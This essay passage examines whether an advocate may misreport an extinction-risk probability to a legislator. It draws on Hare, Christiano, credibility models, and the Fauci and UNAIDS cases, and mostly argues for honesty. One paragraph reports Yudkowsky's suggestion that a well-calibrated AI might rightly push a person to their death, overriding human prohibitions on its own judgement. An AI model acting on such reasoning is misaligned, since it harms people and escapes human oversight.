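An exception that depends on the speaker's beliefs is much more dangerous. If witnesses may misreport whenever they believe it would prevent a disaster, the rule will bind only those who aren't very worried or who doubt that lying would help. One commenter on the reply objected along these lines that rules exist to override people's conclusions about consequences. To coordinate people with different beliefs and values, a rule has to bind even those who think it is wrong in their case. That includes the advocate whenever she calculates that reporting "20%" would save more lives than reporting "5%".

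## The reply from two-level consequentialism

A rule consequentialist has to call the advocate's lie wrong even if the advocate has worked out its consequences correctly, which is why Smart could accuse the theory of rule worship. A two-level consequentialist can admit that a lie with the best consequences would be the right act, but doubts that the advocate can recognise one. She calculates that lying would save 60,000 more lives in expectation, and he questions how often people who reach such figures are right.

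### Hare's archangel and prole

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare gave the theory its fullest form in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He had already described its two main characters, the archangel and the prole, in a lecture, *Moral Conflicts* (1978). The archangel has superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses. In any new situation he sees the consequences of every option at once and picks whatever is best for everybody concerned, so he has no use for rules or habits. The prole, whose name comes from George Orwell's *1984*, can't reason critically about morality even when he has plenty of time. He relies on simple principles learned from other people.

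Hare thought that each of us resembles both the archangel and the prole to some extent and at different times. He called the archangel's kind of reasoning *critical thinking* and the prole's reliance on principles *intuitive thinking*. We need critical thinking to choose our principles and to decide between them when they conflict. According to *Two-level utilitarianism*, Hare also allowed critical thinking when something highly unusual about a case makes us doubt that our principles fit. Otherwise we do better to follow principles that we have absorbed so deeply that we feel bad about breaking them. Similarly, a driver would soon crash if he decided afresh at every moment how to steer and brake.

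Hare calls an act right if an archangel would choose it, and rational if it is, roughly, the act most likely to be right. So an advocate who refuses to lie on the one occasion when lying would have saved lives acts wrongly, but she may still be acting rationally.

A principle that would work very well if people followed it correctly can still be a bad one to teach them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* gives the example of a rule permitting adultery when a marriage is breaking up anyway. Followed correctly, the rule might do more good than a flat prohibition, but people who want to commit adultery and are good at rationalising will convince themselves that a great many marriages are breaking up. The advocate's exception, which permits misreporting to listeners who would under-react to the truth, is open to the same abuse.

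Unlike Hooker, Hare chooses principles for use in the actual world. He can ask which habits the advocate should have when some other witnesses are already lying, so the ideal world objection doesn't apply to his view in the same way.

### Why the advocate is a poor judge of her own lie

Hare used lying as an example of how critical thinking can go wrong. He said we too easily persuade ourselves that a lie that gets us out of trouble does us a lot of good and others little harm, when an impartial look would show that the indirect harms are much greater than the gains. He called this "cooking" our thinking to suit our own interests, and thought we need firm dispositions partly to prevent it.

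The advocate wants to save lives, not get herself out of trouble, but she can still easily misjudge the lie. The benefit is vivid to her because she knows the legislator's name and the date of the vote. The harms fall on people she may never meet, such as patients who lose a treatment because one of the legislator's colleagues reused her number a year later. She would also gain personally if the bill passed after her testimony, because she would become the witness who changed a legislator's mind, and more people would ask for her advice.

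On the earlier figures, each percentage point by which she underestimates the chance of exposure lowers the expected value of lying by 10,000 lives. She put that chance at 2%. If it is actually 8%, lying is no better than honesty, and if it is 20%, lying is worse by 120,000 expected lives. She has much less to gain if she has overestimated the chance, because even with no risk of exposure, lying would beat honesty by only 80,000.

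Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a more general reason for self-distrust in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008). He suggests that people evolved to believe sincerely that they would rule better than the current leaders, but to use power for their own benefit once they had it, because ancestors who did this left more descendants. If so, a person's belief that seizing power would benefit everyone is weak evidence that it would. Yudkowsky compares this to running on corrupted hardware. He recommends that, for the good of the tribe, people follow a rule against cheating to seize power, even when doing so would benefit the tribe.

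He considered wording the rule to cover only cases where cheating *seems* beneficial, but thought people would reply that in their case it really is. The advocate would presumably say the same about her 60,000 lives.

Yudkowsky also discusses an example in which someone can save five people from a train only by pushing one person in front of it. He considers it a dodge to answer that no human can be as certain of the consequences as the example assumes, because people do face real choices of this sort. He still keeps the ordinary prohibitions himself, and describes the prohibition on humans as "just consequentialist reasoning at one meta-level up". But he allows that an AI with well-calibrated estimates and no tendency to be corrupted by power might be right to push. This AI has the same role in his argument as the archangel has in Hare's.

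Overstating a probability to a legislator is much less extreme than staging a coup, but it gives the advocate some control over a decision that voters assigned to the legislator, and it keeps the legislator from noticing. The evolutionary explanation is speculative, and Yudkowsky mentions historical statistics about such reasoning without giving any. But his argument depends only on the more modest claim that people overestimate the good done by acts that increase their own influence.

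### Correcting the estimate

We can express this distrust as a calculation. Let one unit be 30,000 expected lives, so that the advocate's estimate for her lie is +2. Suppose that lies told in the public interest have an average net value of −1, compared with honesty, and a standard deviation of 1. If the values follow a bell curve, about one such lie in six does more good than harm. This distribution is the *prior*, which is what a sensible person would expect of the lie before seeing the advocate's calculation. Suppose also that the errors in estimates like hers average zero and have a standard deviation of 2.

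Write $m$ for the prior mean, $\tau$ for the prior standard deviation, $x$ for her estimate and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of its error. The corrected estimate is

$$m + w(x-m), \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

The weight $w$ determines how far her calculation should move us from the prior. Here it is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. Her estimate is 3 units above the prior mean, so our estimate should rise by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, from −1 to −0.4. She should therefore expect the lie to lead to 12,000 more deaths, even though she calculated that it would save 60,000 lives.

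If the standard deviation of her errors were only 1, the weight would be 0.5 and the corrected estimate would be +0.5, or 15,000 lives saved, so a sufficiently accurate advocate should sometimes lie. But a standard deviation of 2 isn't especially pessimistic, since underestimating the chance of exposure by six percentage points would produce an error of that size. Her estimate would then have to exceed +4, or 120,000 lives, before the lie was worth telling. By her own figures, the lie would save fewer lives than that even if nobody could ever find out.

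The formula also assumes that she is as likely to underestimate the value of a lie as to overestimate it. If Hare is right about cooking, she is more likely to overestimate it, and we should subtract the usual exaggeration before applying the formula. If she typically overrates her lies by 1 unit, her +2 becomes +1, and the formula then gives an estimate of zero even with the smaller errors.

An unbiased advocate still has a problem, because she chooses what to say by comparing estimates. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased. The chosen option's estimate must be at least as high as the estimate for the option that is really best. That second estimate is accurate on average, and the chosen option can't be worth more than the best one,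 so the chosen option's estimate is on average too high or, at best, accurate.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces an example in which every option is worth 0 and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85 with three options and 1.54 with ten. If the advocate considered saying 10%, 15%, 20% and 30%, and chose 20% because it came out best, part of its apparent advantage is probably luck. The effect would be smaller than in the example because her errors aren't independent. If she has misjudged how this legislator reacts to experts, all four estimates will be wrong in much the same way. But if she does a calculation like this before every hearing and lies only when lying comes out ahead, she will tell a disproportionate number of lies whose value she has overestimated.

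Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat such estimates sceptically and combine them with a prior, as we did above. This raises the question of where the prior comes from, which Ben-Haim calls the problem with the method. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that the correction is guaranteed to remove the bias only if the prior matches reality. The advocate's answer changes a good deal with small changes to the assumptions:

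| Prior mean | Prior standard deviation | Standard deviation of her errors | Weight on her estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | +0.4 |
| −1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | +0.5 |

If she thinks lies like hers do neither good nor harm on average, the correction makes her estimate smaller but never turns it negative. So she and her critics will argue about which lies are like hers. Lies governments tell to win support for a war suggest a low prior, and lies people tell to hide refugees suggest a high one. The historical record is also a biased sample, because it mostly contains lies that somebody exposed and may omit an undetected lie that saved thousands of lives.

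An advocate can't avoid the problem by asking other advocates how well their lies worked. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* describes a method that sets the prior partly from the average of the estimates, but that average is also too high if everyone who considers telling a useful lie overrates it.

### Christiano's integrity test

In *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes his way of acting with integrity while still deciding by consequences. He weighs the consequences of each option as if choosing it caused everyone to know that he is the kind of person who chooses it. For example, if you have told him a secret and he is thinking of passing it on, he imagines that you had known he would. You probably wouldn't have told him, so he considers how bad it would have been never to hear the secret and counts that against passing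 it on.

To apply this test, the advocate must imagine that the legislator knows she says 20% whenever she believes 5% and thinks overstating would help. He would then discount her 20%, even when she really believed it, and she would lose the five-point gain she hoped for. Understating has the same problem, because if he knew she lowered her numbers for nervous audiences, he would hear "1%" and wonder what she really believed. But she would be happy for everyone to know that she lies to terrorists, so she could still say "20%" on television to stop one from releasing a plague.

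The legislator can't read her character this well, so it is odd for someone who cares about actual consequences to pretend that he can. Christiano answers that people's expectations of you come from past dealings with you and with similar people, your reputation, reasoning about what you would probably do, and the way you look and sound. He thinks almost all of these sources give you a reason to behave with integrity. If together they account for everything people expect of you, pretending that your choice determines their expectations should lead to about the same decisions as tracing each influence separately.

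This depends partly on an unusual view of rational choice. By the time the advocate testifies, the legislator has already formed most of his opinion of her, and her testimony can't change the past. Christiano accepts *updateless decision theory*, on which you should follow the policy that would have been best to have all along, even if another act looks better now that you know your situation. An ordinary act consequentialist counts only her testimony's future effects, so on his view the pretence exaggerates the harm of lying.

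Christiano also argues that hiding a lie well makes it less safe than it looks. He compares a 50% chance of detection with a 5% chance, and gives three reasons why people might react about ten times as strongly when they detect the less visible misconduct:

- If they want to deter it, a penalty that they can impose only a tenth as often must be ten times as large.
- They have about a tenth as many examples of such behaviour to learn from, so each example tells them nearly ten times as much.
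- People are especially suspicious of someone who cheats when she probably won't get caught, and treat it as better evidence of her real character.

The advocate's earlier calculation assumed that exposure would reduce the bill's chances by 20 percentage points however well she hid the lie. If Christiano is right, exposure does more damage the less likely it is. Suppose the damage is 20 points when the chance of exposure is 20%, and is inversely proportional to that chance. The expected loss is then always 4 points. At a 2% chance of exposure, the lie is worth 4.9 − 4 = 0.9 points, compared with 3 for honest testimony, and hiding the lie more carefully would never make it the better choice.

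But a proportional reaction at 2% would mean a loss of 200 points, and no bill can lose more than 100, so most of the damage would have to fall on her other work. One commenter objected that people rarely know how likely a liar thought she was to get caught, and that their anger doesn't follow a theory of deterrence. This is a good reason to doubt the tenfold figure, but a weaker reaction might be enough. At a 2% chance of exposure, she loses her advantage over honest testimony if the damage is 95 points, nearly five times the original figure.

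Christiano says he will probably lie if someone asks a question he doesn't want to answer and refusing would itself reveal the answer. That exception is harder to justify for an advocate whose silence would reveal to a legislator that her number is embarrassing. A friend who asks about your health can cope with knowing that you sometimes lie about it, but a legislator who knows that witnesses lie about awkward probabilities can't rely on the numbers he asked for. The advocate could avoid misreporting by following another commenter's suggestion to decline some harmless questions as well, so that nobody can tell which refusals matter.

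Christiano prefers his test to a rule like "my word is inviolable". He finds such rules too demanding, because the people who take promises most seriously rarely make any. He also finds them too weak, because an ally who honours only the literal content of her word isn't much better than one with no scruples. An advocate who quotes Hinton's 10–20% and leaves out her own 5% also fails his test, since she wouldn't want the legislator to know that she chooses her facts this way.

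Hoffman, in *Taking integrity literally*, objects that the test gives too much weight to what other people want from you. If your neighbours support the Nazis and would feel betrayed to learn that you were hiding a Jewish family, their disappointment shouldn't count morally. Christiano had replied that you should imagine your neighbours learning only that you *would* behave subversively if you were a dissident, not that you are one. Hoffman answers that this isn't safe for them to know either, because such regimes distrust anybody with principles of their own.

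The advocate could face a much milder version of this pressure. If her colleagues regard anyone who says "5%" as a traitor to the cause, their disappointment weighs against telling the truth under the test. Hoffman thinks people are bad at working out in the moment when to cooperate and when to treat others as adversaries, and that principles make this easier. The advocate could decide in advance that she owes the accurate number to the person who asked for it, whatever her colleagues hoped she would say.

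Six years after writing the essay, Christiano still broadly endorsed it, but with less conviction. He had become more sympathetic to moral intuitions that consequentialism doesn't explain, and thought his earlier attempts to justify them by their consequences involved some motivated reasoning. He was also more hesitant about retaliation. But he found some of the consequentialist arguments for ordinary morality more convincing than before, and still considered straightforward integrity an unusually robust conclusion.

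### Making honesty more than a tactic

Even an advocate who always passed Christiano's test might be trusted less than someone who simply hates lying. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints*, an essay from August 2022, compares two excellent surgeons. Neither would ever kill a patient for organs, Andrew because he finds murder abhorrent and Bob because he thinks the risk of discovery is too great. Most people would choose Andrew, because Bob might conclude, rightly or wrongly, that discovery was almost impossible. Since Bob wants patients, he has a good consequentialist reason to become more like Andrew.

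A *side constraint* is a limit on how a person may pursue her goals, and the essay recommends that consequentialists adopt some and value them for their own sake. In practice, they would mostly do this by not overriding their ordinary moral feelings. The legislator has the same reason to prefer a witness who abhors lying. Suppose a witness is honest only to protect her institute's reputation. She would have no reason to lie about next year's wheat harvest, where little is at stake. But she might lie about the risk of human extinction if she decided that the legislator's vote mattered more than her institute's reputation. He would therefore be less able to trust her about extinction, where he most needs an honest answer.

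One commenter asked why the consequentialist shouldn't pretend to have the constraint. The essay assumes that other people can partly see our motives, and another commenter suggested that someone who abhors lying reacts to it with anger that is hard to fake. But someone else replied that a consequentialist surgeon could be just as outraged by organ theft, because he understands how much harm it would do. The legislator may meet the advocate for only half an hour, and he is a much worse judge of her motives than a friend or colleague. So the extra trust she gains from him may be small, and the argument is stronger for people she has known for years.

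It is also unclear how to adopt a constraint deliberately. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* says the change needs to be more or less irrevocable, since people won't rely on a commitment that a clever argument could undo. But few people can decide to find something unthinkable. According to the essay, the change isn't always worthwhile, because someone with a real constraint must sometimes refuse an act that would do more good. For example, an advocate with a constraint against misreporting would tell the truth even on the rare occasion when she was right that a lie would save 60,000 lives.

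A strong aversion to lying can also lead people to deceive themselves. Hoffman discusses Christiano's example of someone who is running ten minutes late and tells his friend he will be five minutes late. He believes it, because he won't lie but wants to look less careless than he was. An advocate who could never say "20%" while believing 5% might gradually come to believe 20%. She would no longer be misreporting, but the legislator would be just as badly informed. Hoffman reduced his own lateness bias by imagining the journey without leaning towards the arrival time he wanted. Similarly, the advocate could settle on her estimate, and perhaps write it down, before she thinks about what it might achieve.

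### Holding a rule while knowing its purpose

Hare's theory requires the advocate to feel that she mustn't lie, while knowing that this feeling is useful because it tends to have good consequences. Bernard Williams doubted that she could do both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that a disposition like honesty is a way of seeing a situation. An honest advocate sees the legislator as somebody to whom she owes the truth, whereas Hare's archangel sees only outcomes and regards her honesty as a means to them. Williams thought that nobody can see the situation both ways at once.

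Hare compared a person who thinks at both levels to a military commander, who can think during the same battle about the details of tactics, the overall aim of victory and the principles he learned in training. But a commander can drop a principle without regret as soon as it stops helping him win. Hare himself insisted that moral principles aren't "rules of thumb" of this kind, which a navigator, for example, can depart from without guilt.

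In *Moral Conflicts*, Hare imagines smuggling a young woman out of East Germany in his luggage. When the guards ask what is in the trunk, he lies, and feels guilty even though he is sure he ought to lie. He thinks he would be a worse person if he felt no guilt. This shows that a principle can keep some emotional force when we override it. But guilt alone might not stop the advocate, and the rule fails if she feels terrible about telling the legislator 20% but says it anyway.

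A better comparison may be a recovering alcoholic who refuses even one drink. He knows that the rule exists to protect his health, and that one glass at a wedding might do him no harm. This knowledge needn't weaken the rule, because he also knows that the rule is meant to stop him from acting on the thought "one glass will do me no harm". The advocate can treat the thought that one false number would save lives the same way. She can examine the reasons for her rule when she has time to reflect, and still refuse to reconsider it during a hearing.

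This reply works only while she distrusts her own judgement. If years of checked predictions showed that she estimated the effects of her testimony very accurately, she would have less reason to follow the rule. Williams's objection would then be stronger, because she would be keeping a rule whose purpose no longer applied to her. The objection also applies to anyone who wants to be honest out of respect for the listener, since Hare can explain why it is useful to feel that respect but not why the legislator deserves it.

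### Whether extinction is the exceptional case

The advocate might accept all of this for ordinary lies but argue that human extinction is different. Hare allowed critical thinking in highly unusual cases, and the end of humanity would be one. The advocate also has weeks to prepare her testimony, so she isn't making the kind of hurried decision that Hare thought required intuitive thinking.

However, his own example of an exceptional lie isn't much like hers. At the Berlin Wall, he knows what will happen if the guards open the trunk, and the lie has to work only for a few minutes. The advocate is guessing how one legislator will react to a number, and how that reaction will affect a vote, a policy and eventually the survival of humanity. Although her subject is extinction, her situation at the hearing is ordinary for an expert witness. She may also have ten more hearings before the vote,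 but the extra time doesn't help much if she spends it improving a biased argument.

Hare warned against rejecting a good principle because of rare exceptions. He compared this to refusing to wear a seat belt because a belt occasionally traps someone in a burning car. If belts reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increase it in 5%, it is rational to wear one. But he also said we must weigh how good or bad the effects are in each kind of case, as well as how often it occurs. An advocate of misreporting can reply that one successful lie about extinction could outweigh many harmful lies about smaller things.

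As with the risk of exposure, higher stakes can magnify the harm of a lie along with its benefit. If the advocate's estimate, its errors and the prior all grow tenfold, the corrected estimate changes from −0.4 to −4. If we instead keep the prior of −1 with a standard deviation of 1, which we might have drawn from everyday lies, and her estimate is +200 with errors of 200, the corrected estimate is still about −1. That can't be right either, because this prior treats a lie with effects on that scale as practically impossible, and a lie about her subject might have them.

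A fair prior for lies about extinction therefore has to be wider than one for everyday lies. Its mean is also much harder to choose, since nobody has a record of past extinctions that lies did or didn't prevent. This uncertainty affects the case for honesty as well as the case for lying, but an advocate of lying can't resolve it in her favour by pointing out how much is at stake.

### What "naive consequentialism" leaves unanswered

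Critics of the advocate's argument sometimes call it *naive consequentialism*, meaning that it counts the immediate benefits of an act and ignores the wider effects. The criticism is fair if she has thought only about the vote. But she has also allowed for the chance that the lie is exposed, compared the lie with her best honest testimony, and considered other people who might hear the number. A critic who still calls her naive has to name a harm she left out or explain why she shouldn't trust her estimate of the overall effect.

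Distrusting her own judgement is a good answer only if her errors tend to favour lying. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky imagines minds whose errors run the other way, because they overestimate how much their self-interested acts harm other people. They would need the opposite rule to keep them from refusing to breathe for fear of using somebody else's oxygen.

Some advocates may have a mild form of that bias about lying. Someone who takes pride in being truthful would damage her self-image by saying "20%", and her friends would probably judge her harshly if they found out. She therefore has motives to exaggerate both the costs and the benefits of the lie, and which motives are stronger probably varies by person. An advocate whose donors reward frightening numbers should worry more about overestimating the lie's value than an academic whose career depends on a reputation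 for accuracy.

Suppose the advocate underrates her useful lies by 1 unit, so that her +2 should be +3. With the original prior and errors of 2, the corrected estimate is −0.2, and she still shouldn't lie. With errors of 1, it is +1, or 30,000 lives saved, which favors lying. A critic would then need evidence that she is less accurate than she thinks, or that lies like hers have usually done more harm than the prior assumes, to persuade her not to lie.

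## Whether a false number costs credibility that will be needed

The most obvious harm a critic can name is that the advocate may lose credibility. If the legislator finds out that she believed 5% when she told him 20%, he may ignore her at the next vote, even if she is telling the truth that time. How much she could lose depends on how often she will need him to believe her again, and on whether people actually stop listening to speakers whose numbers turn out to be wrong.

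### Sobel on earning belief and spending it

Economists treat credibility as something a person can build up and then use. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, considered someone who must decide whether to trust an adviser without knowing her motives. An unreliable adviser would also claim to be reliable, so the adviser can show her reliability only through her actions. She therefore benefits from consistently giving accurate and valuable information. Sobel used this to explain how long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts. But he also described situations in which the adviser benefits from exploiting the trust she has built.

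A simple version with two meetings shows how that can happen. It uses the states, actions and losses from Morris's model of the adviser who fears looking biased, but multiplies the listener's loss at each meeting by that meeting's importance. The listener learns the true state after each meeting. This time the adviser is either a *friend*, who shares his losses and always tells the truth, or an *enemy*, who gains whatever he loses. The listener starts out 80% confident that the adviser is a friend.

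In the last meeting, an enemy has no further use for her reputation, so she lies. The listener allows for this and chooses only 0.8 when she says that the state is 1. If the state is 0, he loses 0.64 per unit of importance. If he had already caught her lying, he would ignore her, choose 0.5 and lose only 0.25. Keeping his trust until the last meeting is therefore worth 0.39 per unit of importance to an enemy.

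Now suppose that he believes whatever he hears at the first meeting, and that the last one matters five times as much:

| At the first meeting, the enemy | Her gain now | Her gain at the last meeting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 1.00 | 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 | 2.25 |
| Tells the truth | 0.00 | 5 × 0.64 = 3.20 | 3.20 |

She tells the truth at the first meeting, so he is right to believe her then. Whenever the last meeting matters more than about 2.6 times as much as the first, an enemy behaves exactly like a friend until the last meeting and then deceives him. If he trusted her less to begin with, she would have less credibility to protect. If he were 60% confident that she was a friend, she would wait until the last meeting to deceive him only if it mattered more than about nine times as much as the first.

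An enemy in the model is dangerous because she wants the legislator to hold a false belief at the meeting that matters most. The advocate wants the same thing when the subject is extinction, even though she thinks of herself as his friend and may be one in the ordinary sense. She doesn't want him to suffer, and she expects the false number to save lives. But if he understood that she wanted him to hold a false belief about extinction, ten years of accurate advice about smaller risks wouldn't reassure him much, because someone who planned to use her credibility to mislead him would have given him the same advice.

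### Credibility at the end of the world

An act consequentialist can turn Sobel's reasoning into an argument for lying. A reputation is valuable only for what it helps someone achieve, and it will be useless after human extinction. The advocate should therefore sacrifice her reputation for accuracy to influence the vote that gives her the best chance of preventing the catastrophe.

It is true that extinction would make any unspent credibility worthless. However, the advocate herself thinks there is a 95% chance that humanity will still exist in ten years. Legislators will then still be voting, and she will still want them to listen. The possibility of extinction lowers the expected value of credibility a decade from now by only about 5%. Someone who thought extinction 95% likely would have a much better reason to spend his reputation now, but he hardly needs to overstate the risk. (He may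 be tempted to understate it, if legislators would think him mad, and then the argument does help him.)

The advocate also doesn't know which vote will be the last useful one. If she spreads her 5% evenly over the decade, the risk is about 0.5% a year, so this year's vote is very unlikely to be the last before extinction. She could reply that votes may stop helping long before anyone dies, for instance once a company builds a system that nobody can later switch off. That is a better argument, but it requires her to know that this moment is close, and anyone who has worked on a bill for a year will be inclined to think that everything depends on the bill.

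An advocate for even a single cause needs people to believe her at many decisions. After a safety bill passes, somebody has to fund the regulator and write the detailed rules, and the bill's opponents will probably try to repeal it. On the earlier figures, a lie with a 2% chance of exposure before the vote saves 60,000 more expected lives than her best honest testimony. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that the lie comes out in the year after the vote, and that nobody listens to her from then on. Her honest testimony would save 120,000 expected lives at each later vote of the same size, so the risk of exposure loses 24,000 expected lives per vote. Three such votes more than cancel the gain. If the later chance of exposure were also only 2%, it would take 25 votes to cancel it. The lie therefore has to stay secret for as long as she needs people to believe her, which may be much longer than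 it takes to pass one bill.

Legislators can also read the argument for using up credibility at the end. A legislator who knows that advocates save their lies for the decisive vote should trust them least when they say that vote has come. In the two-meeting model, he already moves only 80% of the way at the last meeting. Suppose instead that he expects every adviser, well-meaning or not, to say "high" there regardless of the facts. He then learns nothing from hearing it, and a good reputation has no value at that meeting. The previous meeting then becomes the last one at which a lie could work, so he should expect a lie there. By the same reasoning, he should stop believing the adviser at the meeting before that, and so on back to the first.

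Two things can prevent this. If some advisers would never lie, like the friends in the model, he has a reason to listen to all of them. And if nobody knows which meeting is the last, he can't reason backwards from a fixed end. But then the advocate can't know when to use up her credibility either, so the uncertainty protects his trust partly by making her plan harder to carry out.

### How listeners could find out

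Nobody can check a stated probability of extinction against the outcome, so listeners can learn of the lie only from evidence about the speaker. The advocate may have written her actual estimate in a private message, or given it in a staff survey that somebody later leaks. The risk of exposure grows with every colleague who knows the estimate, and it continues after they leave the institute and fall out with her.

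She may also contradict herself. If she tells a committee 20% in the morning and says 5% on a podcast that evening, a journalist only has to compare the two. If the statements were two years apart, the difference would prove very little, because honest people change their minds. An honest advocate can protect herself with a dated record of her estimates and her reasons for changing them, but a dishonest one would have to falsify that record and keep it consistent with whatever she tells her friends.

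A person's conduct is weaker evidence of what they believe than people often suppose. An advocate who really believed that the probability of catastrophe was 20% would still pay into a pension, because she would think it 80% likely that she would need the money. A critic therefore can't infer from her pension that she is exaggerating. Saving is more suspicious in someone who says 90%, but even he might do it out of habit, or because his employer does it for him. It is practically impossible to tell from how someone lives whether they believe 20% or 5%.

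The legislator doesn't need proof, though. He can stop listening as soon as he suspects that she distorts her numbers. This makes lying riskier, but it also means an honest witness can lose credibility through no fault of her own.

Finally, the person who lied may reveal it herself. If she thinks the lie was justified, she has less reason to be ashamed of it, and may explain it to a reporter once she believes it has had its intended effect. Sidgwick's doctrine would require her to keep it secret for much longer, perhaps permanently. In two well-known public health cases, people who had tailored alarming or reassuring figures to their audience later described doing so.

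### Fauci and the herd-immunity figure

A population has *herd immunity* when enough of its members are immune that a virus can no longer keep spreading. In December 2020, as the first COVID-19 vaccines reached Americans, Anthony Fauci was the best-known government scientist advising them. His account of how he chose the number he gave the public for the share of people who must be immune raises the same problem, though that share is not a probability of catastrophe.

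The Washington Times (2020) traced his earlier estimates, and Governing (2020) recorded the one he gave on 15 December. He then discussed the threshold with The New York Times, in an interview that other papers reprinted as *How much herd immunity is enough* (2020). A few days later he revised his estimate again.

| When he gave the figure | Share of people who must be immune |
|---|---|
| Early in the pandemic | 60–70% |
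| About a month before the interview | 70–75% |
| 15 December 2020 | 75–85% |
| In the interview, as the "real range" | 70–90% |
| A few days after the interview | 75–80% |

Fauci told the Times that he had said 70 to 75% when polls showed only about half of Americans willing to take a vaccine. When newer surveys put the share at 60% or more, he thought, "I can nudge this up a bit," and went to 80 or 85%. According to the article, as quoted by Townhall, he believed that stopping the virus might take close to 90%, and had hesitated weeks earlier to raise his public estimate because so many people seemed reluctant. He still wouldn't say 90% in public because he wasn't sure enough people would volunteer to reach it and feared the figure would discourage them.

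In Fauci's defence, new evidence also contributed to the increase in his estimate, and he stressed that nobody knew the real herd immunity threshold. His range ran from 70% to 90%, so he could say that 70 to 75% was possible. But most people who heard that figure would have assumed it was his best estimate. He picked the lower end partly because of how they would react, which is like rounding in a convenient direction. If he already thought the threshold was nearer 90%, he understated it.

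Fauci gave the explanation to a reporter himself, rather than being exposed by a leak or a rival calculation. The Washington Times described him as admitting that he had intentionally moved the goal posts according to what he thought Americans were ready to hear. KTVU's *Fauci claims herd immunity numbers were 'guestimates,' settles on 75-80%* reported that he rejected that accusation and called the earlier numbers "guestimates". Anyone who then heard "75 to 80%" had reason to wonder whether he believed that figure or had chosen it because he thought they could bear it.

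The lower figure may have helped. More people were willing to take a vaccine by late December, when several polls found about 20% unwilling. But the polls had gone up and down all year, and the first good results from vaccine trials came out in the same weeks. It is equally hard to say how much trust he lost, because many Americans had already made up their minds about him during the arguments over masks. He could at least have said "somewhere between 70 and 90%" from the start, which was true, and he would have had nothing to confess later.

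### The presentation of HIV figures

Elizabeth Pisani worked on HIV for ten years, at first for UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on the disease. In her book *The Wisdom of Whores* (2008), she described how she and her colleagues had made HIV statistics as alarming as they could. Spiked's *The authorities have lied, and I am not glad* (2008), a critical review of her book and of one by the epidemiologist James Chin, says that she freely acknowledged manipulating the figures for their scare value. She called this "beating up" the figures and insisted that it was hugely different from making them up, but the reviewer wasn't convinced.

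Chin made the more serious charge, alleging that UN experts had deliberately overestimated the epidemic and that estimates and projections of HIV were "cooked" or invented. Pisani denied this. According to the Mail & Guardian, she said they had presented the figures "in their worst light", which she regarded as the ordinary journalistic craft of making a dull story dramatic. If Chin is right, the experts misreported on a very large scale, whereas if Pisani is right, they did something closer to choosing which true facts to stress.

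In 2007 UNAIDS cut its estimate of the number of people infected with HIV worldwide by roughly a sixth, from more than 39 million to about 32.7 million. This doesn't settle the dispute over misreporting, since an honest estimate can also fall when better data arrive, but it did show how a downward correction can damage credibility. According to aidsmap, Stephen Lewis, a former UN envoy for AIDS in Africa, complained that the report had "undermined public confidence in the reliability of the figures". He thought the world was still billions of dollars short of what the epidemic required, and that doubts about the numbers would make this harder to explain.

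The motive was to get attention and money, and a great deal of money came. Pisani recalled that she and her colleagues used to fantasise about unlimited resources, "like winning the lottery", and the Mail & Guardian adds that the HIV field has in effect won it. The newspaper describes Africans celebrating President George W. Bush for putting one and a half million people on life-saving drugs. An act consequentialist could reasonably say the frightening figures were worth a good deal of embarrassment if they contributed to that.

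But the order of events doesn't show that the figures brought in the money, since donors also had plenty of accurate reasons to care about AIDS. Pisani herself condemned the global strategy as a waste of money that was causing deaths, and dismissed as nonsense the British campaign that told everyone they were at risk. Donors who believe such a message may spend heavily on people in little danger and neglect people in great danger. The exaggeration can then do harm even if it raises funds and nobody ever discovers it, as when the advocate's 20% gets a bad bill passed.

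Pisani suspected that she would never work in the field again, but she attributed this to her claim that HIV is mostly about people doing stupid things for pleasure or money, not to her account of the figures. So neither case shows clearly how much a speaker loses by being exposed.

### Experiments on candour and trust

Experimenters can compare what people think after hearing different messages, which historians of a single scandal can't do. Most of the relevant experiments come from the pandemic. They test candour, vagueness and reversed forecasts rather than misreporting itself.

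*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports preregistered experiments on representative samples of more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some participants read vague reassurance about a vaccine and others read open descriptions of its good or bad features. Openness about bad features made people less willing to be vaccinated but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make them more willing, and it lowered their trust and made them more inclined to believe conspiracy theories. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Petersen explains that evasive messages make people feel that somebody may be misleading them.

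Petersen and colleagues found that when people read bad news about a vaccine, their trust rose but their stated willingness to take it fell. An act consequentialist can use this result, because it gives an official who cares only about vaccinations this month a reason to hide the vaccine's bad features. But she would have to hide them more effectively than the vague messages did. A confident false "1%" isn't vague, and might reassure people for as long as they believed it.

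Candour need not reduce trust, even among hostile listeners. The Communication Initiative describes an online trial in April 2021 in which researchers randomly assigned 2,928 British adults to one of three messages about COVID-19 vaccines. One was a persuasive text adapted from the National Health Service website, which simply called the vaccines safe and effective. Another was a balanced version that included side effects and uncertainties and treated vaccination as a personal choice. The third was the persuasive text with minimal changes. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, summarising what appears to be the same trial, reports that people found the balanced message no less trustworthy than the persuasive one, and that those with neutral or negative opinions of the vaccine found it slightly more trustworthy. If politicians react the same way, an advocate gains most by admitting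 what she doesn't know when she speaks to sceptical legislators.

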